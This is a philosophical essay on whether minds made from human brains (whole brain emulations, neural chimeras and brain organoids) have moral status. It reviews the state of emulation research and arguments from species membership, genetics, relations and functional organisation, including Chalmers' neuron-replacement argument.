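# The moral status of minds made from human minds, and the objection from species purity

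## What minds could be made from human minds, and what is moral status?

A human-derived mind is a mind, or a possible mind, that people make from the structure or cells of a human brain, rather than one that begins with a human birth. Current examples are mice and rats with living human cells in their brains, and small pieces of human brain tissue in dishes, though the tissue may have no mind at all. Nobody has yet built a computer model of a whole human brain.

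Bioethicists and philosophers have argued about such minds for two decades, mostly about animals with human cells. Some object on the ground of species purity. They hold that making a human-derived mind is wrong because it mixes the human species with something else, or blurs or breaches its boundary, whether or not it harms anyone. Others appeal to human dignity, a worth that nobody may trade against other goods, or to what the new being could feel. Because the debate about species boundaries developed around these animals, its arguments need a further step before they apply to a computer model, which has no human cells and no animal host.

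The cases differ in what the maker takes from the source person, the human being whose brain is copied or whose cells are used. Whole brain emulation copies the structure of the brain but uses none of its cells. Neural chimeras and brain organoids use living cells but keep none of the source person's memories, because the cells grow new connections in a new place.

### Taking the structure: whole brain emulation

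A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's parts and their causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers first record the living brain with electrodes or with fluorescent molecules that light up when neurons are active. The recordings show when each neuron fires and how strongly it responds, which researchers cannot learn from the wiring alone.

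Scanning comes next, and it destroys the brain. After death, technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then write equations for how each neuron adds up its inputs and when it fires, copy the connections from the map, and adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches the recordings. To run the model, they feed it signals from a simulated body and let its output move that body, which changes the next round of signals. With these methods, the source person would die before the emulation started.

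The distance still to cover is largely a matter of scale, as these figures from Zanichelli and colleagues show.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Largest wiring map at the level of synapses | whole brain | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |
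| Most neurons recorded at once | tens of thousands | about 1 million | about 100 |

In the human sample, people have fully checked only 104 of some 16,000 cells.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a connectome cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, but these figures ignore that mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that checking a mouse connectome would alone cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the leader of the survey project, now estimates that the entire mouse connectome, including the checking, would take about $100 million and five years. That estimate relies on new ways of enlarging tissue, colour-coding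 neurons and automating the checking, which nobody has yet used to map an entire mouse brain.

Money would not supply the data that brain emulation still lacks. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling single neurons apart, and present methods cannot do this in mammals because light scatters too much in deep tissue. Anyone who emulates a mouse or a human being will therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their shape and chemistry, and there is no reliable method for this. Existing brain maps also leave out most of the molecules that set the strength of a connection. Neuroscientists don't yet know which details a faithful emulation needs, or whether they include hormones or the glial cells that surround neurons.

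With enough computing power, a simulation can match the human brain's neuron count despite these gaps. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate about five minutes of activity in 86 billion neurons, at 1/120 of natural speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but MRI cannot show individual cells, so the simulation did not reproduce the wiring of any particular brain. Asimov Press notes that it gave each neuron about 600 connections on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

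The nearest thing to a working emulation is a virtual fruit fly, which the company Eon Systems showed in a video early in 2026. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quoted the company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), supports a smaller claim.

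The fly's brain is a model that the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It takes its connections from the real wiring map and treats each neuron as a simple unit that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. One number, the same for every synapse, sets how strongly neurons affect each other. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, which is good evidence that wiring carries a great deal of information about feeding and grooming. Shiu's team did tune its one free number on the feeding circuit, though, so success at feeding is a less independent test than it looks. (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of their survey, declare that Shiu, one of the survey's authors, holds equity in Eon.)

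Eon joined this brain to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes taste and touch signals to the matching neurons and reads the activity of a handful of the cells that carry commands down to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000. Separate controllers, which had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, turn these signals into leg movements. Eon's engineers chose by hand how far a given neuron's firing should turn the fly. The simulated vision hardly affects what the fly does, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely absent. Eon's team warns against taking the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. That seems right, because in the video, activity in a real wiring map starts and steers movements that the controllers had already learned.

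In September 2026, a newer map that includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord prompted many amateur demonstrations, including one in which a simulated fly played the video game *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the *Beat Saber* fly had learned one track and could not play others. The Carboncopies Foundation, which exists to advance emulation, also acknowledged in *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) that no one has a validated working model of any brain, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. The Allen Institute, where one of the survey's authors works, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades.

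A digital duplicate is a language model trained on someone's diary, letters or messages until it writes as that person would. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a model trained on a diary to distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches those outputs by reproducing what causes them. A diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The duplicate contains nothing of the brain's structure or cells, so it does not count as a human-derived mind, however closely it resembles the person in conversation.

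### Taking living cells: neural chimeras and brain organoids

A neural chimera is a non-human animal with living human cells in its brain. A brain organoid is a small piece of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from human stem cells, which they can make from an adult's skin or blood. Medical researchers use both because animal models of human brain disease are often misleading and they cannot cut into living patients for research. Human cells in an animal or a dish give them a closer model of the human brain.

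Han and colleagues (2013) reported the best-known chimera experiment in *Forebrain Engraftment by Human Glial Progenitor Cells Enhances Synaptic Plasticity and Learning in Adult Mice*. They put human precursors of glia, the cells that support neurons and influence the signals between them, into the brains of newborn mice whose immune systems could not reject them. By adulthood the mice had large numbers of human glia, which kept their larger human form and passed calcium signals along about three times as fast as the mouse cells did.

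The connections between the animals' neurons also strengthened more readily after stimulation, a process called long-term potentiation that neuroscientists regard as a basis of memory. The mice did better in a maze, remembered better where objects stood, and learned more readily to fear a tone or place that came with a shock. Mice that received mouse glia instead showed no such gains, so neither the surgery nor the extra cells alone can explain the result. Porsdam Mann, Sun and Hermerén (2019), in *A framework for the ethical assessment of chimeric animal research*, judge that these abilities were still far from human, but they take the experiment as a sign that more capable animals might be possible, against an earlier view that the risk was negligible.

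In *Maturation and Circuit Integration of Transplanted Human Cortical Organoids*, Revah and colleagues (2022) placed human organoids in the part of newborn rats' brains that handles touch. The tissue grew, and its neurons connected with the rats' own and became more complex than neurons kept in a dish. When the researchers moved the rats' whiskers, human neurons responded. The team also made the human cells sensitive to light and taught the rats that activity in those cells meant water was available. After the training, activating the cells with light was enough to make the rats lick for water.

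So human neurons had become part of how a rat sensed things and sought rewards. Yet the rats showed no obvious change in movement or memory, whereas the mice, whose neurons were still mouse neurons, learned better. These are only two experiments, but they suggest that the human tissue an animal carries is a poor guide to its abilities compared with testing them.

### What moral status is

A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, while smashing the neighbour's vase wrongs only the neighbour, because the vase has no interests. Moral status may come in degrees. Full moral status is the status people agree ordinary adult humans have, and among other things it makes it wrong to kill one of them to save several others. Most people who think the dog matters would not give it that much protection.

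Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A laboratory mouse that suffers when it gets a shock is sentient, and many philosophers think that is enough to give it some moral status, even though it has no conception of its own future. It is less clear whether moral status requires sentience. Many people believe that a patient who has permanently lost consciousness still has claims on others, such as a claim that they not use her body in ways she had refused.

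A person is a being with enough self-awareness, reasoning, autonomy and related capacities, whatever its species. Porsdam Mann and colleagues take their list of capacities from the philosopher David DeGrazia, who also includes language, sociability, moral agency and intentional action, and does not define personhood by any fixed subset of them. On this account, a three-year-old child is a person but not yet an autonomous agent, and some great apes may be persons too. An intelligent visitor from another planet would be a person without being human, and if it reasoned and talked but had never felt pleasure or pain, it would be a person without sentience. Whether an emulation could be a person without sentience is a separate question.

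A newborn baby has feelings but little reasoning or self-awareness, yet nearly everyone gives it full moral status. Porsdam Mann and colleagues assume that persons have full moral status, and infer that beings with too few of the listed capacities have only partial status. This inference holds only if personhood alone confers full status, which the example of newborns puts in doubt. For human beings, they appeal to the law, which recognises dignity in all humans whatever their capacities. They judge chimeras by capacities alone, so a cognitive change matters morally to the extent that it increases capacities such as awareness, autonomy and sociability. By that measure, the mice with human glia may have gained a little, but they remained very far from personhood.

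### What we owe such a mind, and whether to make it

Deciding whether it is wrong to make a human-derived mind does not settle what people owe that mind once it exists, or vice versa.

Whether it was wrong to create something is a separate question from what moral status it has. Suppose a hospital scans the preserved brain of a patient who had refused permission, and the resulting emulation is plainly a person. The hospital wronged the patient, but this does not entitle it to delete the emulation to put things right, just as a crime at a child's conception does not lower the child's standing. Now suppose a laboratory grows a brain organoid from cells that the donor gave only for cancer research. If the organoid cannot feel anything and has no interests, nobody owes it anything, but the laboratory has still wronged the donor. High moral status also does not make it wrong to create a being,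 since parents create beings with full moral status every day.

How a being should be treated and whether it should be created are related questions. If a chimera would live in constant pain, its sentience is a reason against making it. Knowing beforehand that a laboratory will treat a new mind badly is a similar reason. But the argument still needs a premise about when it is wrong to create a being whose life will go badly, and a theory of moral status does not supply one. Porsdam Mann and colleagues hold that nobody should treat a being of any species in a way that falls short of its moral status. A defender of species purity could accept that principle for every chimera now alive and still want laboratories to make no more of them.

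## Does human origin by itself give a mind moral standing?

Suppose technicians scan the preserved brain of a woman called Ruth and run an emulation of it, called the scanned twin. Elsewhere, engineers who have never heard of Ruth design a mind from scratch. By coincidence, this mind, called the designed twin, matches the scanned twin in every detail of its present state. The twins have the same abilities and experiences, and both remember a childhood by the sea. Ruth had that childhood, but the designed twin remembers things that never happened.

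If human origin by itself gives a mind moral status, the scanned twin must have some moral status that the designed twin lacks. Minds of human origin may be more likely to feel, but that can't explain the difference, because the twins feel exactly the same things.

Philosophers have tied moral status to membership of the human species, loyalty among its members, the genes behind moral agency, and relations between people. They were mostly arguing about animals, embryos and disabled people, so their views need extending to cover emulations, chimeras and organoids.

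### Membership of the human species

On the simplest view, every human being has full moral status just by being human. This includes newborn babies and adults with severe cognitive disabilities, who lack many of the capacities of persons. Critics call the view speciesism, which means favouring one species over others without sufficient justification. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous. The philosopher François Jaquet lists Carl Cohen's *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986) among the defences of speciesism. Cohen argued that rights exist only among beings who can make moral claims on each other and respond to them. In his view, humans are beings of that kind, and a man who loses the ability through illness still belongs to it, so nobody should test human beings for the ability one by one.

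Neither twin belongs to the human species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* (2009) explains that biologists define a species by which organisms can breed together, by genetic isolation, by shared ancestry or by a cluster of traits. An emulation has no genes and cannot breed, and biologists do not count scanning as descent. It shares many mental traits with human beings but hardly any bodily ones. A rat with some human neurons still belongs to its own species.

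The organoid is not a human being either, although its cells carry a complete human genome. A kidney's cells do too, and a kidney is human without being a human being. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams illustrates this distinction with Jonathan Glover's remark about embryos that someone who expected a chicken dinner and got an omelette of fertilised eggs would have a complaint. The point is stronger for an organoid, which will never grow into a human being. So species membership, taken strictly, gives no status to the emulation, the chimera or the organoid, and it gives the scanned twin no advantage over the designed one.

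Cohen's appeal to kinds is more flexible, perhaps too flexible. If the scanned twin belongs to the kind "emulations of human adults", whose typical members can reason about right and wrong, then even a badly damaged emulation would have rights. The same damaged emulation would have none if it belongs to the kind "computer programs", because typical programs cannot reason this way. Biology determines what kind of thing a dog or a baby is, at least for most purposes, but not what kind of thing an emulation is, so anyone who already believes that the damaged emulation has rights can choose the kind that supports that belief.

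### Loyalty to one's own species

People who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building send help without first asking what the victims can do or think. In Williams's view, "it's a human being" is reason enough. Singer and his allies think this reason needs support from something more relevant, such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy. Williams asks why those should matter. If the answer is that people value them, people value human beings too. If the answer is that the world is better for containing them, someone must be able to judge that from outside all human concerns, and Williams thinks nobody can. A preference for human beings can therefore reflect their importance to us without implying that they are important to the universe.

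Racists and sexists might say the same about their own groups. Williams replies that they seldom treated race or sex as a reason in itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they excluded. People who favour humans do so openly and usually without such claims. Williams admits that this difference does not prove that the preference is innocent. The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that it is an accident of history, since a racist could also treat race as a bare reason. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a fact about people can be deep without being necessary. Savulescu's objection still has some force, because anyone who says that loyalty to a species needs no further support should be able to explain why loyalty to a race does.

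Williams argues that species loyalty makes sense as a moral idea. He imagines aliens who are wise, kind and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They propose to remove human prejudices and, if necessary, much of human culture. Some people would collaborate with them on principle, while others would resist in the name of humanity, much as a people might defend its culture against a larger neighbour. Williams thinks the resisters would appeal to a loyalty that humans already have and seldom need to mention.

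Neither a rat with human neurons nor an organoid can share this loyalty or resent being excluded from it, but an emulation could do both. Williams takes a human being to be an animal of a particular species, which excludes the scanned twin. Yet the scanned twin remembers a human life, argues as humans do and might well join the resistance, and the designed twin would join with equal conviction.

The twins also weaken Williams's contrast between racism and the preference for humans. He remarks that people have to justify this preference only to other humans, because no other animal can ask for a justification, and that oppressed groups come of age when they start to speak for themselves. Either twin could speak for itself from its first day. If people told it that its suffering counted for less simply because it was not human, it could ask what that had to do with it. Williams himself says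 that racists invented their false claims because they had to answer this question. He also thought that anyone who met his aliens and asked only how "we" should treat "them" would have badly underestimated the problem. Grau, who defends Williams, allows that a non-human could have a moral status equal to a human being's or higher.

### The genetic basis of moral agency

In *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, Liao (2008) looked for a way to give all human beings rights without favouring them as a species. He proposed that having the genetic basis for moral agency is enough for a being to have rights. The being need not be a moral agent, have the potential to become one, or belong to a species whose normal members are moral agents. But the genes must be active and work together in the right way, which Liao calls integration. A newborn qualifies, and so does an adult whose brain failed to develop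 normally, as long as the genes for moral agency are intact. If a human being and a turtle are both about to be run over and a passer-by can save only one, the passer-by must save the human because of the human's rights.

An emulation may pass Liao's test even though it has no genome. According to Grau's *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account* (2010), Liao does not think the basis has to be genetic, and a machine with something "functionally similar" would have rights too. The emulation of an adult would presumably pass, since it already has the structure that moral agency needs, although Liao writes of a basis for the development of agency and an adult has finished developing. Either way, the result is the same for both twins.

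The organoid has the genome that the emulation lacks, and some of the genes that build a human brain are active in it. It is harder to say whether these genes work together in the right way, because, as Grau complains, Liao does not explain what counts as integration. Liao also has whole organisms in mind, and an organoid is not one. But if an organoid did pass the test, a piece of tissue that had never felt anything would have a stronger claim to rescue than a chimpanzee.

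Liao imagines something like a chimera, a cabbage that receives the human genes for moral agency. He suggests that if the cabbage integrates the genes, it may no longer be a cabbage and may have rights. In the rats that Revah and colleagues studied, human neurons joined the animals' own circuits and helped guide their behaviour, but the human genes still directed only the human cells. On a natural reading of Liao, such a rat has integrated the cells but not the genes, so it has gained no rights.

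Grau's best objection concerns a girl named Betsy, who has a genetic disorder and will never be a moral agent. Her doctors report that the fault lies outside the genes for moral agency, so her parents can conclude from Liao's account that she has rights. The doctors then discover that they mixed up her results with another child's. Betsy actually lacks one of the relevant genes, so she no longer qualifies for rights under Liao's test, though nothing about her mind or prospects has changed. Liao offered only a sufficient condition, so Betsy might have rights on some other ground, but Grau points out that Liao has not supplied one. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) maintained that Grau's objections do not defeat the account.

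Grau also asks why anyone should value the basis of moral agency where it can never produce any. He imagines a lawnmower with the right hardware and software, so damaged that it will never think or feel, which would outrank an ape on Liao's account. If a machine's equivalent of the genes is as good as the genes, the likely explanation is that people value both for the agency they normally make possible. That seems right to me as a reading of the cases, and

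 it leaves human origin with nothing to contribute, since a designed machine can pass Liao's test as easily as a scanned one.

### Relations to other people

Eva Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, denies that a person's worth depends on which capacities they have. She starts from relations of care and from the fact that every human being is some mother's child. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also mention relations to others as a possible source of moral status, but they do not pursue the idea.

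This is the only view so far that could give the twins different moral standing. Ruth's daughter may recognise her mother in the scanned twin, visit it and worry about it. Nobody has any such tie to the designed twin. But the tie depends more on Ruth's family than on her brain. If Ruth had died without relatives or friends, her emulation would start out as alone as the designed twin. The designed twin would also soon form ties of its own if a family took it in.

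Genetic kinship gives odd results here. An organoid grown from a woman's skin cells shares nearly all of her genome, as an identical twin would, while her child shares only half. Human cells in a rat's brain match their donor just as closely. Yet nobody thinks the organoid is the woman's sister or the rat is part of the donor's family. For Kittay, the relation that matters is care, and a laboratory technician who looks after the rat every day has more of that relation to it than the cell donor does.

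But care alone cannot explain moral status, because a baby does not lose hers when everyone abandons her. Kittay could reply that somebody ought to be caring for the baby. That is surely true, but something about the baby must explain why.

### Humans who lack the capacities of persons

All four views draw support from the case of human beings who will never be persons. Singer judges each individual by its actual characteristics and accepts that some humans therefore have no higher status than some animals. Most people find this implication hard to believe, and it counts against basing status on capacities alone.

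Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argues that most people are not speciesists. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* describes a lecture in which he used the example of Superman, who belongs to another species but whom nobody regards as mattering less because of it. Kagan argues that people care about personhood, including whether an individual could have been a person. A man with a severe cognitive disability from birth could have been a person if his early development had gone differently, whereas a dog could not. Kagan calls such a man a modal person. On his view, modal personism, the man's interests count for somewhat more than the dog's if the two have similar mental capacities.

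Suppose a fault damages both twins as they start to run, leaving each with roughly the mind of a dog. On Kagan's view, each would count for more than a dog because it could have been a person. This explains why a damaged emulation might deserve special consideration, but it applies equally to a damaged mind that engineers designed.

Chimeras raise a further problem for the view that the possibility of becoming a person raises a being's status. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, imagines a dog that receives new genes and slowly grows more brain tissue until, after several years, it is a person. On this view, ordinary dogs might have the higher status once the technique exists, and so might a rat that could receive enough human neurons. Kagan can avoid this result by counting only beings that have lost the chance to become persons. McMahan finds that arbitrary, because a chance that is still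 open seems to matter at least as much as one that has been lost. The restriction could also rank an infant born without most of its brain above a healthy newborn, unless the newborn's greater actual capacities make up the difference.

McMahan holds that each of us is essentially a conscious being, so nothing without the capacity for consciousness could ever have been one of us. If he is right, Kagan's view gives no moral standing to an organoid that has never been conscious. The same argument excludes many of the disabled humans whom Kagan hoped to include.

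Kagan himself is not confident that modal personism can survive criticism. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* questions whether anyone can support it with more than intuitions about cases. Singer observes in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that natural law ethicists have long defended a similar view and critics have long attacked it. Modal personism remains a serious attempt to explain why disabled humans matter as much as people think they do. Even if it succeeds, the explanation depends on whether a being could have been a person, which can be true of a being that did not come from a human brain.

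### The case against origin

Bostrom (2001) took the opposing view in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, stating without qualification that how a being came into existence does not affect its moral status. This is too strong if taken literally. If something goes wrong in the womb and a child develops without a brain, the way the child came into existence has surely affected its status.

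Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a more careful version, the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination (ontogeny is the way a being develops). It holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence. The child without a brain is no exception, because it differs from other children in having no mind, and it has the same status as any other child in that condition. A companion principle makes the same claim about substrate, arguing that whether a being is made of silicon or neurons matters in itself no more than skin colour does.

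The twins fit the principle, but the principle still needs an argument. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that few people still believe that bloodline or caste determines moral status, and that even opponents of human cloning accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. These examples all compare one human being with another. Someone who thinks human origin matters can agree that how a human being came about is irrelevant to moral status, and still think it matters whether a mind came from a human being.

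Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, take on that defender directly. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If one being deserves a degree of moral consideration that another does not, some relevant difference between them must account for it.
2. Some possible artificial intelligences do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
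3. Therefore some possible artificial intelligences deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

Without the first premise, one of two beings could count for more even if they were alike in every way that matters, which would make ethics arbitrary. Someone who thinks species membership matters morally can accept the premise and reply that being human is the relevant difference. The premise does not refute that reply, but it does require anyone who ranks the scanned twin higher to say what the relevant difference is. Since the twins match in every present state, that difference must lie in their histories or in their relations to others.

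The second premise carries the dispute. To support it, Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. A being's body or materials matter only through their effects on what it thinks and feels and how it relates to others. (They may still affect what people owe it in practice. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, argues that a being's physical form shapes what it can want and do, so that people cannot work out their obligations to it from its mental sophistication alone.)

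Schwitzgebel and Garza's first reason is that every influential modern secular theory of moral status appeals only to properties of these kinds. This reason relies on agreement among theories, and Liao's account is at least a difficult case for it, since his test can separate Betsy from a child with the same abilities and prospects. Their second reason is that the claim seems intuitively clear once someone considers a wide range of cases in vivid detail, which they draw from science fiction about robots, simulated people and group minds. Later, replying to the objection that biological species matters in itself, they imagine two societies. In one, some people have artificial brains that work much as natural ones do. In the other, makers assemble some people from raw materials as infants, with no human ancestors. In both societies, neither these people nor their friends know about the difference.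 Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would be a "cruel moral mistake" to lower anyone's status when the truth comes out.

The infants made from raw materials are a better test than the clone because they have no human origin. If their neighbours learned this, it is hard to see how it could justify treating their pain or plans as less important than before. Schwitzgebel and Garza warn against relying too much on intuitions about strange minds, and someone firmly committed to the view that moral standing depends on species membership may not share this intuition. But it is easier to trust because the people in the example are not strange to anyone who knows them.

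Another of their arguments gives less support to the designed twin's moral standing. In it, surgeons replace a small part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that does exactly the same job, and she keeps her rights. They continue until her whole brain is artificial. If no single replacement took away her rights, she still has them at the end. The argument supports the claim that materials do not matter, provided that the replacements preserve her consciousness. It does not show that origin is irrelevant, because the woman was born to human parents and has lived a human life.

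### Forgeries, children and special duties

The scanned twin has a history that the designed twin lacks, and history can affect value. A perfect forgery of a Vermeer is worth less than the original, even if the two are identical in their present state. Some philosophers go further and hold that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its history or relations, a possibility Grau mentions in his discussion of Liao.

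The painting, though, has no interests. A vandal who slashes the Vermeer wrongs its owner and the people who would have gone to see it, but not the canvas. The comparison could show that the scanned twin is worth preserving as a record of Ruth, like her letters, which might be a good reason to keep a backup. It gives no reason to think that the scanned twin's headache matters more than the designed twin's. The designed twin is a forgery only if somebody passes it off as Ruth, and that person would be responsible for the fraud.

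A parent's preference for his own child is a closer comparison, because both children have interests. A father who can rescue only one of two drowning children may save his daughter, and most people would think something was wrong with him if he tossed a coin. In saving her, he does not judge that the other child matters less. A lifeguard unconnected to either family has no reason to prefer the daughter, and the other child's father has a reason to save his own child first. If the daughter had higher moral status, all three would have a reason to save her first.

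The same test applies to the twins. In a fire at the data centre, Ruth's daughter may have good reason to save the scanned twin, while the designers may have reason to save the mind they made and took responsibility for. A firefighter who knows how each twin came about, but has no tie to either, seems to have no reason to choose between them. The father's preference also has limits. He may rescue his daughter first, but he may not take the other child's kidney for her. Likewise, Ruth's daughter may not delete the designed twin to run her mother's emulation on a faster computer. Her relation to the scanned twin gives her duties to it but doesn't reduce what she owes the other.

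Species loyalty looks like the father's preference on a larger scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people owe special duties to relatives and fellow citizens even though families and nations change their membership over time, so blurred boundaries alone do not make the human species morally irrelevant. But Williams's resisters have a reason to side with humanity that a visiting alien would lack, just as the lifeguard lacks the father's reason. Williams would object that human beings cannot judge their own loyalties from an alien's point of view, but they do not need to, because people already distinguish within human life between favouring their own and thinking that others count for less, as parents do whenever they teach a child to be fair to other children.

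A mind's history could still affect its moral status when it has no present capacities. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that a person's past mental life may count, as it seems to for a patient who will never wake up. Suppose both twins are files on a disk and neither has ever run. The designed file is a plan for somebody who has never existed. If Ruth's life counts as part of the scanned file's past, deleting that file might wrong somebody in a way that deleting the other would not. Whether it counts depends on what a copy can inherit from the person it came from. If it does, the relevant fact is that the file continues Ruth's life, which an organoid grown from her skin would not do, even though it would also have a human origin.

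## Is human origin evidence that a mind can feel?

In the example, the scanned twin and the designed twin feel the same things by assumption. We couldn't assume that about two real programs, and nobody knows how to check by examining them. Human origin may therefore be useful evidence that a mind can feel, even if it gives the mind no extra moral status.

Suppose an emulation of Ruth's brain and a digital duplicate trained on her letters both complain of a headache. When Ruth complained of one, the brain activity that went with the pain also made her speak. The emulation complains because it runs a working copy of that mechanism. The duplicate produces the same words because they often come next in letters like hers. It may therefore reproduce her reports of pain without reproducing any of what caused them.

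The difference affects how much we should conclude from behaviour. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that we should presume aliens are conscious if their behaviour is as sophisticated as ours. They don't extend this presumption to machines designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness, because the design explains those signs without our having to suppose that the machine feels anything.

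An emulation would show the signs for a different reason, but its makers could spoil the evidence. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest measuring fidelity by how closely an emulation's behaviour matches the original person's, and adjusting the model to get the best match for the budget. That might be what a customer wants, but if engineers adjusted Ruth's emulation until it talked like her, it would be hard to tell whether its complaints came from the copied mechanism or from the adjustments. It would be better to adjust the emulation to match recordings of her neurons, and use her way of talking only to test the result.

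Human origin is evidence of what a mind feels, but only because it is evidence of how that mind is organised. Engineers who knew they had built a mind with the same organisation from scratch would have equally good evidence of what it feels.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

All this assumes that anything with the right organisation can feel, even a computer. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for that assumption. His argument also gives a reason to think that the woman whose surgeons replace her brain bit by bit stays conscious, which the earlier discussion of her case assumed.

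Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, starts from the idea of functional organisation. To describe a system's organisation, one lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states and any inputs produce the next states and the outputs. The description leaves out what the parts are made of. Chalmers holds that if a system is conscious, anything with the same organisation, in enough detail and in the same state, has exactly the same experiences. For a brain, he thinks, a description of the neurons is probably detailed enough. He argues by assuming the opposite and following it through:

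1. Suppose that a robot has silicon chips organised just like a certain man's neurons, but feels nothing.
2. Replace one of the man's neurons with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same ones. The rest of his brain carries on as before.
3. Replace the neighbouring neurons in the same way, connecting the chips directly to each other, until no neurons remain. The man is watching a basketball game with a throbbing headache, and at every stage he says and does what he would have done anyway. At the end he is a copy of the robot.
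4. He had experiences at the start and has none at the end, so they must either have vanished at a single step or faded gradually.
5. If they vanished at a single step, swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, switched off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
6. If they faded, then somewhere in the middle there was a man, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who saw pale pink while praising the bright red shirts and felt a twinge while complaining of a throbbing head. Joe is awake, rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels.
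7. Both outcomes are very hard to believe, so the robot probably has experiences after all.

Some patients, such as people with blindness denial who insist that they can see, do make mistakes like Joe's. But their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as it ever did. Experience also fades as people fall asleep, but they don't go on believing that they are wide awake. Chalmers allows that experience could come in degrees, and objects to what the halfway stage would be like. His argument therefore differs from the claim that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed.

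So far the argument shows at most that the robot feels something. It might still feel the wrong things, such as pain while it reports comfort, and that would be worse for it than feeling nothing.

Chalmers has a second argument for this possibility. If a man sees red where his silicon copy sees blue, then somewhere between them are two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines installing a silicon version of that tenth in the first system as a spare, with a switch between it and the original. Each flip would change the colour the man sees when he looks at an apple. Yet he would never notice, however closely he looked, because his brain's organisation is the same in both positions. Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than the case of Joe.

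Chalmers admits that the second argument doesn't exclude every difference. It leaves open the possibility that two physically identical people see different colours because they were born in different hemispheres. If that could happen, the scanned twin and the designed twin might feel different things purely because of their pasts. But the past would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain or the computer, and he sees little reason to believe in such an effect.

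### Could Joe know that something was wrong?

The philosopher John Searle imagined the replacement going differently. As the chips go in, the patient finds that he is going blind. He wants to cry out, but he hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. In this version, the patient is right about what he is experiencing but cannot report it.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support that knowledge. His horror would be a new mental state, so something in the brain ought to change when it arises. But the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips feel the horror. The patient therefore can't be trapped inside unless thoughts can change independently of everything the brain does.

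This seems a good answer to Searle, but an opponent could still accept that someone like Joe is possible. She might say that people know their experiences partly by having them. If the chips dim Joe's experiences, they also damage his means of knowing about them, even though every signal still arrives on time. In that case Chalmers is not justified in calling him unimpaired. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a draft of May 2026, Pober and Schwitzgebel also think it reasonable to doubt what someone says halfway through the procedure. The chips guarantee that he will report no change, whether or not there has been one.

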